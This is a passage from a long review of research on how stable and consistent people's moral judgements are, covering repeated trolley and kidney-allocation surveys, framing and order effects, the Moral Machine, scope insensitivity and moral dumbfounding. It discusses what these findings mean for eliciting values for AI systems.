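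Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong took this as evidence that most changes were not reasoned, though they acknowledged that people are poor judges of why they changed. The evidence on persistence is weaker than it sounds. If the fivefold odds applied directly to the overall rates of reversal, 14% between the first two sessions and 12% between the last two, only about a third of those who had crossed the midpoint would have crossed back. If answers varied purely by chance, about half would have crossed back, because after one answer on each side the next is equally likely to fall on either side. If the changes of mind had been lasting, almost none would have. On this rough calculation, the data look like a mixture of chance variation and changes that lasted at least a week.

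The dilemmas are meant to be hard, but answers to them switched about as often within a week as answers to general moral statements did over a year or more. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with other researchers' data on statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." Depending on the kind of statement, 13% to 20% of answers switched between agreement and disagreement over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year, compared with 14% for the dilemmas within a week. The comparison involves different people and different questions, but as in Converse's data, a much longer gap did not bring many more changes. We would expect this pattern if answers mostly vary around a fixed balance of considerations.

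### The same kidney patients, session after session

A trolley problem asks people to choose between acting and doing nothing, but surveys for AI systems more often ask them to choose between two actions. Boerstler and colleagues therefore asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each of the ten sessions had 60 of these comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

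When a comparison was repeated, people chose the same patient about 99% of the time if nearly everyone agreed on that patient. On the three controversial comparisons in the second study, they made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never varied on any repeated comparison. Slips of the mouse probably explain little of the variation, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they reversed it less than 2% of the time.

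The 86% figure makes people's answers look more stable than they are, because it measures how often a person gave her usual answer, not how often any two of her answers matched. If everyone gave their usual answer exactly 86% of the time, two of a person's answers picked at random would differ 24% of the time. The actual rate was closer to a fifth, because some people never varied and others split their answers almost evenly. That is somewhat higher than the 14% for the dilemmas, although the dilemmas also allowed people to answer "neither".

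Part of the instability comes from close calls. Boerstler and colleagues added up each person's estimated weights to give every patient a score, and found that people were less consistent when two patients scored nearly the same (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial comparisons). The sampling model would predict this, since the considerations are evenly mixed for such patients. Indifference would also produce this pattern, since someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can switch between them without contradicting herself.

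Participants' inconsistency does not seem to have come from hurrying. On the controversial comparisons, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over those that matched it, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. This doesn't mean that thinking longer made their answers worse, since hard cases probably make people both slower and less consistent.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. They analysed answers from 404 participants who each completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart, with 60 comparisons between two patients in each session. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer sessions, so the results describe the more persistent volunteers. Each patient had eight features, including years of life gained, child dependents, past violent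 crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. Six comparisons, some easy and some hard, appeared twice in every session. In one of the easy comparisons, the first patient would gain fifteen years of life and the second ten, but the second did better on the other seven features. In the hard comparisons, each patient did better on four features.

For each repeated comparison, the researchers measured response stability:

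response stability = times the person chose her usual patient / times she saw the comparison

Someone who chose the same patient in five of six presentations would score 83%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin six times would average about 66%, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. People departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the comparison was harder. People whose choices drew on more features also chose less consistently. Slower answers were again slightly less stable, with stability dropping by about 8 percentage points from the fast end to the slow end of a participant's own range of response times.

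The other measure, model stability, concerns the pattern behind the answers. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to a participant's 60 answers from one session, fitted another to a later session, and had both predict her choices in 10,000 random comparisons. They then corrected the agreement between the two for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

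If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Scores were slightly lower when more time passed between sessions (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests that how people decided actually changed somewhat.

Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same person can differ even when the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this problem in their own data by generating answers from a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the rule agreed 89% of the time, and models fitted to different sessions of a real participant agreed 80% of the time, so only the nine-point difference can be attributed to the participants. Models of two different participants agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same participant. But the researchers fitted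 the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, so those models contained less error than the single-session ones, and the comparison probably understates how much people agreed with themselves.

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models of different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
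|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Used few features at the start and relied more and more on the most important one |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Used more features at the start, then narrowed down in the same way |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with similar weights |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features, with weights that shifted a good deal |

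The sizes of the groups show that the two kinds of stability tend to go together. They do not show how many people are unstable in any absolute sense, because a split at the median puts about half of them below the line however stable they are. The 55 people in the third row changed their answers, but the pattern behind those answers hardly changed, as one would expect of someone who keeps drawing from the same mixed set of considerations.

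Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of a participant's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher on average for the least stable group than for the most stable. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points, but it predicted all four groups less accurately than the small networks did. Much of the difficulty was unavoidable. If a person chooses one of two patients 80% of the time, even the best possible predictor will get a fifth of her answers to that comparison wrong.

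In the least stable group, networks trained on one session also became less accurate over later comparisons in three cases out of four. Steady random variation would produce many errors, but no more in later sessions than in earlier ones. Either these people were changing how much weight they gave to different considerations, or their answers were becoming noisier as they grew tired of the study.

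### Whether most answers staying the same is enough

Defenders can point out that in all of these studies most answers did not change. Helzer and colleagues called their participants' judgements "highly consistent". Psychologists often accept a correlation of 0.70 between sessions as adequate, and the correlations for the dilemmas came close to that. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 46% of people never crossed the midpoint on any of the six dilemmas.

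The 46% who reversed no judgements may not have had firmer views than the rest. If everyone had the same chance of crossing the midpoint on each dilemma as the sample as a whole, about 41% would still have got through all six without a reversal, by luck. Most of the 46% might therefore have reversed a judgement if they had faced more dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found that many people changed a few judgements each, rather than a few people changing many, so removing careless participants would not remove the problem.

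The kidney results give the defence better support. People who had no values bearing on the question could not choose the same patient 99% of the time over ten sessions with the order shuffled. This rules out the critics' strongest claim, that the answers reflect no values. But the easy comparisons are the least informative about any one person, because nearly everybody answers them the same way. To learn how someone weighs years of life against time on the waiting list, researchers need comparisons in which the two favour different patients, and those are the comparisons where a person's answers are least stable.

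How much this matters depends on what the answers are for. Some researchers use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian, meaning roughly that they judge acts by their consequences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that about one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later, which they consider unacceptable. They add that mistakes in moral judgement can be harmful, and that people reasonably demand more reliability from an aeroplane than from a skateboard. Boerstler and colleagues think one session may be enough when researchers have good reason to expect clear preferences, or when 80% to 90% stability is acceptable, but not when the answers will help decide who gets a kidney.

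People may also be more consistent in real decisions than in surveys. Participants may not take a story about a shark or a trolley as seriously as they would a real emergency, and the researchers asked lay people with no stake in the outcome. Doctors or kidney patients might well be more consistent, but neither kidney study included them.

### Moral learning or noise

Knowing exactly who changed which answers wouldn't settle what to do about the changes. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, her later one, some combination or neither. They think this depends on why she changed. Her later answer deserves more weight if she understood the question better the second time, and less if she was tired or distracted.

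The study's own data show how hard it is to tell whether earlier or later answers are the better guide to people's values. Participants in the two groups with stable answers used fewer features as the study went on. The later answers are the better guide if these participants were learning what mattered to them, and consumer research has found evidence that people often simplify complicated ways of choosing with practice. But they may have been saving effort, in which case the earlier answers are better, because people still considered every feature then. It is just as unclear why some participants kept using many features. They might not have settled their views yet, or they might believe that a decision about someone's life calls for weighing every detail afresh.

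The timing of the changes might help show whether people ignored features because they were tired or because they were learning. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were usually about two days apart. If people were tired, they should have ignored more features towards the end of each session and recovered by the start of the next, whereas if they were learning, the simpler pattern should have carried over. Boredom with the whole study would also carry over, so a pattern that lasted between sessions could count against tiredness but could not establish learning.

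An experiment would give clearer evidence. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest having participants read arguments against their own judgements between sessions. If researchers chose at random which dilemmas to present arguments about, they could compare changes in judgement on those dilemmas with changes on the rest. Lasting changes that followed an argument would look like learning, at least if the argument was good. The rate of change on the other dilemmas would show how much people's judgements vary without any new reason.

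Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why people changed, and need to collect their reasons as well. But people's reports about their own choices have problems too. At the end of the last session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the groups with the most stable answers, these ratings were furthest from the weights the researchers had estimated from participants' choices, probably because people said they had considered features they had hardly used.

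## How wording, order and answer options produce contradictions

Researchers test how far people's answers depend on the wording or order of questions by changing something that should make no moral difference, such as a phrase or the order of two stories, while keeping the facts the same. If the answers change, they call this a framing effect. Repeating a question word for word can't reveal it.

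### The disease problem

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another read about deaths:

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
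|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | A one-in-three chance of saving all 600, otherwise nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | A one-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do | 22% |

Both rows offer the same sure programme, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, and the same gamble. Every option saves 200 people on average, so a reasonable person could prefer either the sure programme or the gamble. But anyone who sees that the rows are equivalent should choose the same way in both. Instead, 72% chose the sure programme in the first wording and 78% chose the gamble in the second.

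The usual explanation is that "saved" leads people to compare the outcomes with 600 deaths, so survivors look like gains, while "die" leads people to compare them with no deaths, so deaths look like losses. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to take risks to avoid losses.

Each participant read only one wording, so the contradiction is between the majorities in the two groups, not within any one person's answers. Still, if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

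One objection is that people don't read the two versions as equivalent. David Mandel argued in 2014 that "200 people will be saved" naturally means at least 200, and that "400 people will die" means at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme might save more people than stated under the first wording and let more die than stated under the second, so it would make sense to choose it only under the first. People may also take the wording as a hint, since an official who talks about the lives a programme will save seems to be recommending it.

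### Wording and order in trolley problems

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found similar effects in sacrificial dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. People agreed more readily with diverting the trolley when they read that this would save the five than when they read that it would kill the one. The order of the dilemmas also affected answers in a series where all the dilemmas were of the same kind, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

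Later work suggests that order changes answers to some dilemmas much more than to others. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people who read the lever story first called pulling the lever acceptable, compared with 78% of those who first read about pushing a man off a footbridge. People seem to treat similar cases alike when they notice the similarity, so those who have just condemned the push become less willing to approve of the lever. Order made little difference to approval of the push, which was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

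An order effect of this kind isn't necessarily a mistake. After reading the footbridge story, a reader may notice something in the lever story that she would otherwise have missed, such as the fact that the one person never agreed to die. If so, someone who reads the lever story first should want to revise her answer after reading the footbridge story. In most surveys, researchers don't invite respondents to revisit their answers, so they can't distinguish someone who would revise her answer from someone whose view depends on which story came first.

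The verb or adjective in the question also affects people's answers. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people judging 15 stories called acts "wrong" or "inappropriate" more readily than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These answers don't conflict, because the words differ in meaning. For example, a person who does something wrong may not be blameworthy if they have a good excuse. But a researcher who compares a survey about wrongness with one about blame could easily mistake the difference in wording for a difference in values.

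### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers, even though philosophers have discussed the trolley problem for decades. Order even seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. At the end of the survey, participants judged a version of the doctrine of double effect, which held that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read the side-effect stories first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read the other stories first. Everyone had read the same stories by then, so a difference in what they had learned is unlikely to explain the gap.

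The philosophers might have answered carelessly, or had no settled view of these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested both explanations with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the lever story and one other story, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the other story, the agent either pushed a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or dropped one through a trapdoor.

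Participants rated the lever story 3.2 on average when it came first, on the good side of the midpoint, and 4.2 when it came second, on the bad side. The share who rated the two acts as equally good or bad was 24% when the lever story came first and 45% when the pushing story did. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for other participants. They were no smaller for philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. The shift was larger among ethics specialists than among other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

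The survey asked half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond if the story were different or described differently. It then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, and they treated the two trolley stories as equivalent less often (39% against 54%). So the instructions changed people's answers, but the order of the stories still mattered just as much.

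The same people also answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first version they read was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. Reflection did not reduce this effect either, even though the instructions came close to telling people to try the other wording.

Each participant answered two such problems, one in each wording, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman could check Mandel's objection. If people simply read "200" as "at least 200", the wording should have the same effect on a second problem as on a first. But people who had already answered a problem about lives saved were less likely to gamble on one about deaths than people who started with deaths. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact, and the effect was no smaller for them.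 The order effect is weaker evidence against Mandel's objection than it looks, because people may notice that the problems are similar and repeat their first choice to be consistent, however they understood the words.

The study did not confirm all of the earlier one's findings. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate in both orders (59% and 62%), so the evidence that order changes people's principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts. Fifteen seconds is also a short time to think, and nobody gave the participants an argument or told them that order was affecting their answers. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Cushman, a psychologist, were surprised by their result and were still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from order effects.

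Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, ran a large online study of how irrelevant factors affect the moral judgments of philosophers and lay people. Both groups were biased on average, but philosophers were less biased in two of the five cases, including one whose wording varied between saving and killing. The study found no significant difference in the other three. Training may help people resist a simple change of phrase, though the 2015 results show that it doesn't do so reliably.

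### Whether the effects hold up

According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on priming, in which slight cues are supposed to steer behaviour, has had spectacular replication failures, while research on framing still looks solid. The studies of smells and cleanliness that Muehlhauser and Helm relied on should therefore be treated separately from the ones described here, because a smell in the room, unlike a change of wording, leaves the question itself unchanged.

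*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. Where each group saw only one description, the two groups' average answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, which psychologists call a moderate effect. The effect was about as large for students as for other people, and online as in the laboratory. It was slightly smaller in scenarios without a risk to life, but the difference was not statistically significant.

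Small studies with weak results were scarce in this literature, which suggests that journals rejected them or researchers never submitted them. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing results, the average effect dropped to 0.22. This correction is rough because it assumes the missing results would mirror the published ones, and the published effects varied widely.

If opinion splits about evenly overall, an effect of 0.50 means that the share of people choosing a given option differs by roughly 20 percentage points between the groups, and an effect of 0.22 means a difference of about 9. The original disease experiment found a difference of 50 points, an effect of about 1.2, so it exaggerates how much rewording usually changes answers. Later studies averaged only 0.55 even when they used the original text.

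### The options on the form

A question can also misrepresent people's values by leaving out the answer they would give. The Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed visitors pictures of a self-driving car that could not stop in time. The car would kill one group if it kept going and another if it swerved, and visitors had to choose which group died. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed nearly 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also showed some preference for women, fit people and people of high social status.

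The Moral Machine website had no option for treating the groups alike. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people that option when they asked how self-driving cars should treat, for example, men and women or the old and the young. Most people chose it, and so appeared to want cars to ignore the features by which the Moral Machine had ranked victims.

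A forced choice can give a misleading picture even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose a survey makes people choose between saving a younger person and an older one. 80% think age shouldn't count, so they toss a coin, and the other 20% always save the younger person. The younger person will then be saved in 60% of answers (20% plus half of 80%). That looks like a mild public preference for saving the young, although 80% of people think age shouldn't count.

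The Moral Machine researchers defended their method in a published reply, and their defence has some merit. A strong preference in the results can't come from random choices alone. If 75% of answers spare the younger person, at most half of the people can be choosing at random, because half of random choices would spare the older person. The pictured accidents also differ in several respects at once, so visitors never have to declare that one kind of person matters more. Someone who is asked that directly may choose equality because it sounds better. And when the car must hit somebody, "treat them equally" doesn't specify how it should decide.

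Both surveys may be accurate. A person can think the law should forbid cars from taking age into account and still save the child if she has to choose whom to save. Car designers need to know the first view before they use the second, so a better survey would ask whether a feature should count at all, and only then which way. The kidney survey also omits the first question, so a weight for age estimated from its answers would not show how many participants thought age should be irrelevant.

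### When earlier decisions are a reason to decide differently

People sometimes change their answers between questions because the situation has changed. Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (2023), studied this with an imaginary epidemic and a cure in short supply. Each of 20 questions offered two plans for giving out the cure in phases, with each phase giving priority to elderly people, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public-health advice, military personnel or essential workers. Participants saw how many in each group had already received the cure and how many would die under each plan. They then chose the plan they found morally more acceptable and briefly explained why.

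The researchers described each person's preferences with a formula for the value of a given state of affairs:

value = the sum over all groups of weight × min(share cured, threshold)

A group's weight is how much it matters to cure more of its members, and its threshold is the share cured beyond which curing more adds nothing. Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 3 and a threshold of 40%, and elderly people a weight of 2 and a threshold of 90%. She will put caregivers first until 40% of them have the cure, and then put the elderly first. If she answered a survey question about which group should come first, once early in the epidemic and once late, her answers would seem to contradict each other even though her weights and thresholds had not changed.

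In the averaged results, caregivers came first while few people had received the cure. Essential workers, people who had followed the advice and the elderly gained priority later. The formula partly determined this pattern, because with positive weights it can only describe people who care less about a group once enough of its members are cured. Chen and colleagues found that the inferred preferences fitted the reasons people wrote down, but they had only 33 usable responses and claimed no statistical significance.

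Surveys that ask for many similar choices in a row could inadvertently lead participants to treat them as a series. A participant who has given the kidney to the younger patient ten times may feel that the eleventh should go to an older one, as a hospital might decide if it wanted to treat age groups fairly over time. The researcher would record this as an inconsistency or an order effect. Telling participants whether to treat each choice as the only one or as part of a series would remove this ambiguity.

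### Saving 2,000 birds or 200,000

Some answers look wrong because they stay nearly the same when the facts change. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The average was only 10% higher for the largest number of birds than for the smallest, which was a hundred times lower. Psychologists call this insensitivity to scope.

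Kahneman and others argued that people offer about the same amount however many birds would be saved because they picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and pay according to how much that image upsets them. Another explanation is that people pay for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and one contribution provides that satisfaction as well as another. On either account, the dollar figure shows that people care about the birds but doesn't measure how much they value each one.

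Economists who defend such surveys have blamed the questionnaire, which also told people that the three numbers amounted to much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species, rather than individual birds, had little reason to pay much more for the largest number. Other surveys have found that people pay more for more of a good, so the result does not hold for every question about payment. But before researchers multiply anyone's answer by a number of birds or lives, they have to give different quantities to different people and check whether the amount people will pay rises with the quantity.

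Whether people judge options separately or together may matter even more. In six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants, Sager and co-authors had people judge two acts: killing a person directly to save many others, and killing a person indirectly to save a few. People considered the direct killing worse when they rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing worse when they judged them together. Preferences between bets can reverse in a similar way when people price the bets instead of choosing between them. A natural explanation is that people need a second number to judge how much the number of lives saved matters, just as a person who reads only about 20,000 birds can't tell whether that is a lot.

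The joint comparison isn't necessarily the better guide. Putting the acts side by side makes the numbers stand out and may lead people to neglect a distinction they would defend, between direct and indirect killing.

### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong drew a general conclusion from such findings. By a moral intuition he meant, roughly, a moral belief that a person holds without having inferred it from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument as follows:

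1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where these are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, people's moral intuitions are not justified without independent confirmation.

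The second premise rests on logic. If someone would call pulling the lever right under one wording and wrong under another, and both wordings describe the same act, at least one of the judgements must be mistaken. This shows that the person's way of judging sometimes fails, even if we don't know which judgement is mistaken or which moral theory is correct.

Demaree-Cotton replied that a framing effect alone proves little, since people trust their eyesight even though it sometimes deceives them. She argued that reliability depends on how likely a given person is to have answered differently under the other frame. If 90% of people approve of an act in one wording and 20% in the other, she reasoned, about 70% would switch, and their answers are useless as they stand. If the figures are 52% and 50%, about 2% would switch, and there is little reason to worry.

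Statistical significance doesn't show how many people a frame influences, because it depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. With 10,000 people in each group, a difference between 50% and 52% is significant, though it amounts to one person in fifty. With 25 in each group, a difference between 40% and 60% is not significant and could easily be overlooked, although the frame may have changed the answers of one person in five.

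Demaree-Cotton applied her measure to published experiments. In one, participants judged whether a seller's lie about a car's defect was worse if the buyer was a friend instead of a stranger. When the stories came in one order, 88% thought it was, compared with 66% in the other order, so she estimated a 22% chance that a person's answer depended on the order. Across 30 significant framing effects, an average of 80% of people would have given the same answer in either frame. Sinnott-Armstrong had given a 45% probability of error as a clear example of too much. Demaree-Cotton thought 80% was probably good enough for an intuition to count as justified until there is reason to doubt it, though she said she had only a weak sense of where to draw the line.

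She leaves the disease problem out of her average on the grounds that choosing a programme is different from judging whether an act is morally right. The problem's two wordings produced results 50 percentage points apart, so at most half of the people would have chosen the same way in both. Someone asking whether surveys about policy are reliable has less reason to leave the problem out.

A difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people who would switch answers. In the car experiment, 12% of people given one order denied that lying to a friend was worse, compared with 34% of people given the other. If everyone who denied it in the first order would also have denied it in the second, 22% of people would switch. If none of them would have, 46% would switch, 12% in one direction and 34% in the other. For a similar reason, McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong,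 argue that an average difference between groups cannot be read as one person's chance of being swayed. They conclude that intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, although their own average, before the correction, is also a gap of about 20 points.

To find the true share of people whose answers change with the frame, researchers have to show both frames to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argued for this design in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and used it to test four types of framing effect. But some people will reverse their answers even when the frame stays the same, as happened with 14% of answers to the sacrificial dilemmas after a week. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that sees the same frame twice, and should attribute to the frame only the switching that exceeds that group's rate.

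Agreement of 80% also does not mean that 80% of the answers are correct. A person who would switch is right in one frame and wrong in the other, so if both frames are equally common, 20% switching guarantees only a 10% error rate. But people who never switch may also be wrong, and framing experiments cannot detect their errors. Outside the laboratory, several frames may affect the same judgement. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of changing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Demaree-Cotton acknowledged this possibility and noted that nobody had yet studied how frames combine.

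Framing effects found in trolley problems may not extend to moral intuitions in general. Most of these experiments use strange and difficult cases, and framing effects outside ethics shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes. A change of wording probably wouldn't make people approve of torturing a child, for example. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses an earlier experiment in which framing did not affect people's views about which features of a situation mattered morally. If that result holds up, a person's view that age is morally relevant may be more trustworthy than her judgment about two particular patients.

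A 20-point gap between wordings can turn a minority into a majority in an estimate of how many people favour a policy. The same gap distorts a comparison between two people less if they read identical questions and the wording influences both about equally. An answer that goes against the wording's influence is also more informative than one that goes with it. Of the 72% who chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, at least 50 percentage points, or about seven in ten of those people, would have gambled if they had read about deaths. The 28% who gambled may all have done so under either wording.

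## Whether people's moral answers follow principles they can state

A person can give the same answer under every wording without having a principle behind it. She can also have a principle and misapply it when the wording changes. Framing experiments therefore can't settle whether people's moral answers are unprincipled, and critics who use that word may mean any of three things:

- People follow a principle but can't state it. A participant in the kidney survey might regularly choose whichever patient would gain more years of life without being able to say that this is what she does.
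- People confabulate, which means that they sincerely give a reason that did not cause the judgement. The same participant might say that she chose the patient in greater need, although need made no difference to her choices.
- People follow no principle at all, so nothing general connects one choice with the next.

Each can be true without the others. Someone who confabulates may be following a sensible principle she has misdescribed, and someone who admits she can't explain her choice is not confabulating. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, note that the case that moral judgement is quick and automatic rests largely on people's inability to give a rational basis for their strong convictions. But people who can't give such a basis may still be following a principle.

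### Mistaken reports of causes

The classic evidence for confabulation comes from research on non-moral judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, shoppers described differences in quality that did not exist, and none mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, virtually all of them denied it.

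Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly make someone choose that way. To support this, they compared participants in an experiment with observers who had only read about it. The observers guessed roughly the same influences as the participants reported. If the participants could see into their own minds, they should have done better than the observers. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often name the right cause, but thought this happened mainly when the cause was obvious enough for an outsider to name.

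The shoppers' reasons may have been less mistaken than they look. If people inspected the stockings from left to right and the last pair felt softest, then "it felt softer" was a true report of why they chose it, even if they didn't know why it felt that way. A participant in the kidney survey might likewise say that she chose a patient because he seemed sicker, when he seemed sicker only because his description came last. Her explanation would be incomplete, but researchers could correctly conclude from it that she cares about sickness.

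### Judgements that people keep without reasons

People generally expect to be able to defend their moral judgements, so it is surprising when they can't. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about thirty undergraduates at the University of Virginia about stories meant to be offensive but harmless. In the best-known story, siblings Julie and Mark decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated for research. For comparison, participants also judged the Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected this story to make people weigh reasons on both sides.

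The interviewer argued against whatever the participant said. He or she told participants who mentioned birth defects that the siblings had used contraception, and told those who predicted emotional damage that the story ruled it out. The interviewer also pointed out that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. The researchers described people as dumbfounded if they stubbornly kept their judgement, while visibly puzzled, without reasons to support it. They had no single test for this, but the signs included bare declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!", dropping one argument after another, and admitting they had no explanation.

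For the incest story, 23 participants said at least once that they thought the act was wrong but could not explain why, compared with only 2 for the Heinz story. The share who considered the siblings' act acceptable rose from 20% to 32% by the end of the interview. Haidt told Sommers (2005) that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". He said that some participants were flustered when they ran out of reasons, but others calmly said they couldn't explain it.

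Even on Haidt's reading, these people may have been following a principle. "Siblings should not have sex" is a narrow principle, but a person can apply it consistently without being able to derive it from a deeper one. An interviewer who accepts only harm as a reason will treat it as a failure to answer.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that participants did have reasons but the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning them. They first asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of the story were. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

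Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. These students could choose reasons from a printed list and add their own. The interviewer listed the ways the story ruled out harm and ended by saying that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they gave dropped from 2.0 to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong.

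By Haidt's signs, most of these students were dumbfounded. But all 21 then said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Some had also withdrawn reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address. Ten had appealed to moral rules against incest, which don't depend on harm, but seven of those ten later chose the option about having no strong reason. When the interviewer pointed out such inconsistencies, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume nobody was harmed.

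In the last study, 53 students answered surveys several weeks apart. The researchers treated students as lacking reasons only if they believed the act was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them condemned the act anyway. In follow-up interviews, one of these four said he had only meant to report the social norm, and two changed an answer to remove the conflict. That left one of the 53 students, or about 2%, who qualified as dumbfounded.

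The 2% figure may understate how common dumbfounding is, because 39 of the 53 students could not have counted as dumbfounded however they judged the act. Of the other 14, four initially condemned the act even though their own stated views gave them no grounds to do so. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate.

People may also expect harm because they already think the act is wrong. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that a sincere expectation of harm is still a reason. This is a good reply to the claim that people have no reasons, but if the condemnation came first, the expected harm did not cause it, and a participant who cites the harm is confabulating. Researchers could test whether expected harm causes the condemnation by making the happy ending more believable for some participants, for example by having Julie and Mark look back on the act contentedly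 in old age. If it does, fewer of those participants should condemn the act.

### Later tests of dumbfounding

The psychologist Cillian McHugh has led most of the later work. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a person's judgement rests on it. They also point out that interviewers reduced the number of dumbfounded students in Royzman's study from four to one by confronting them with their inconsistencies, which is itself a form of social pressure.

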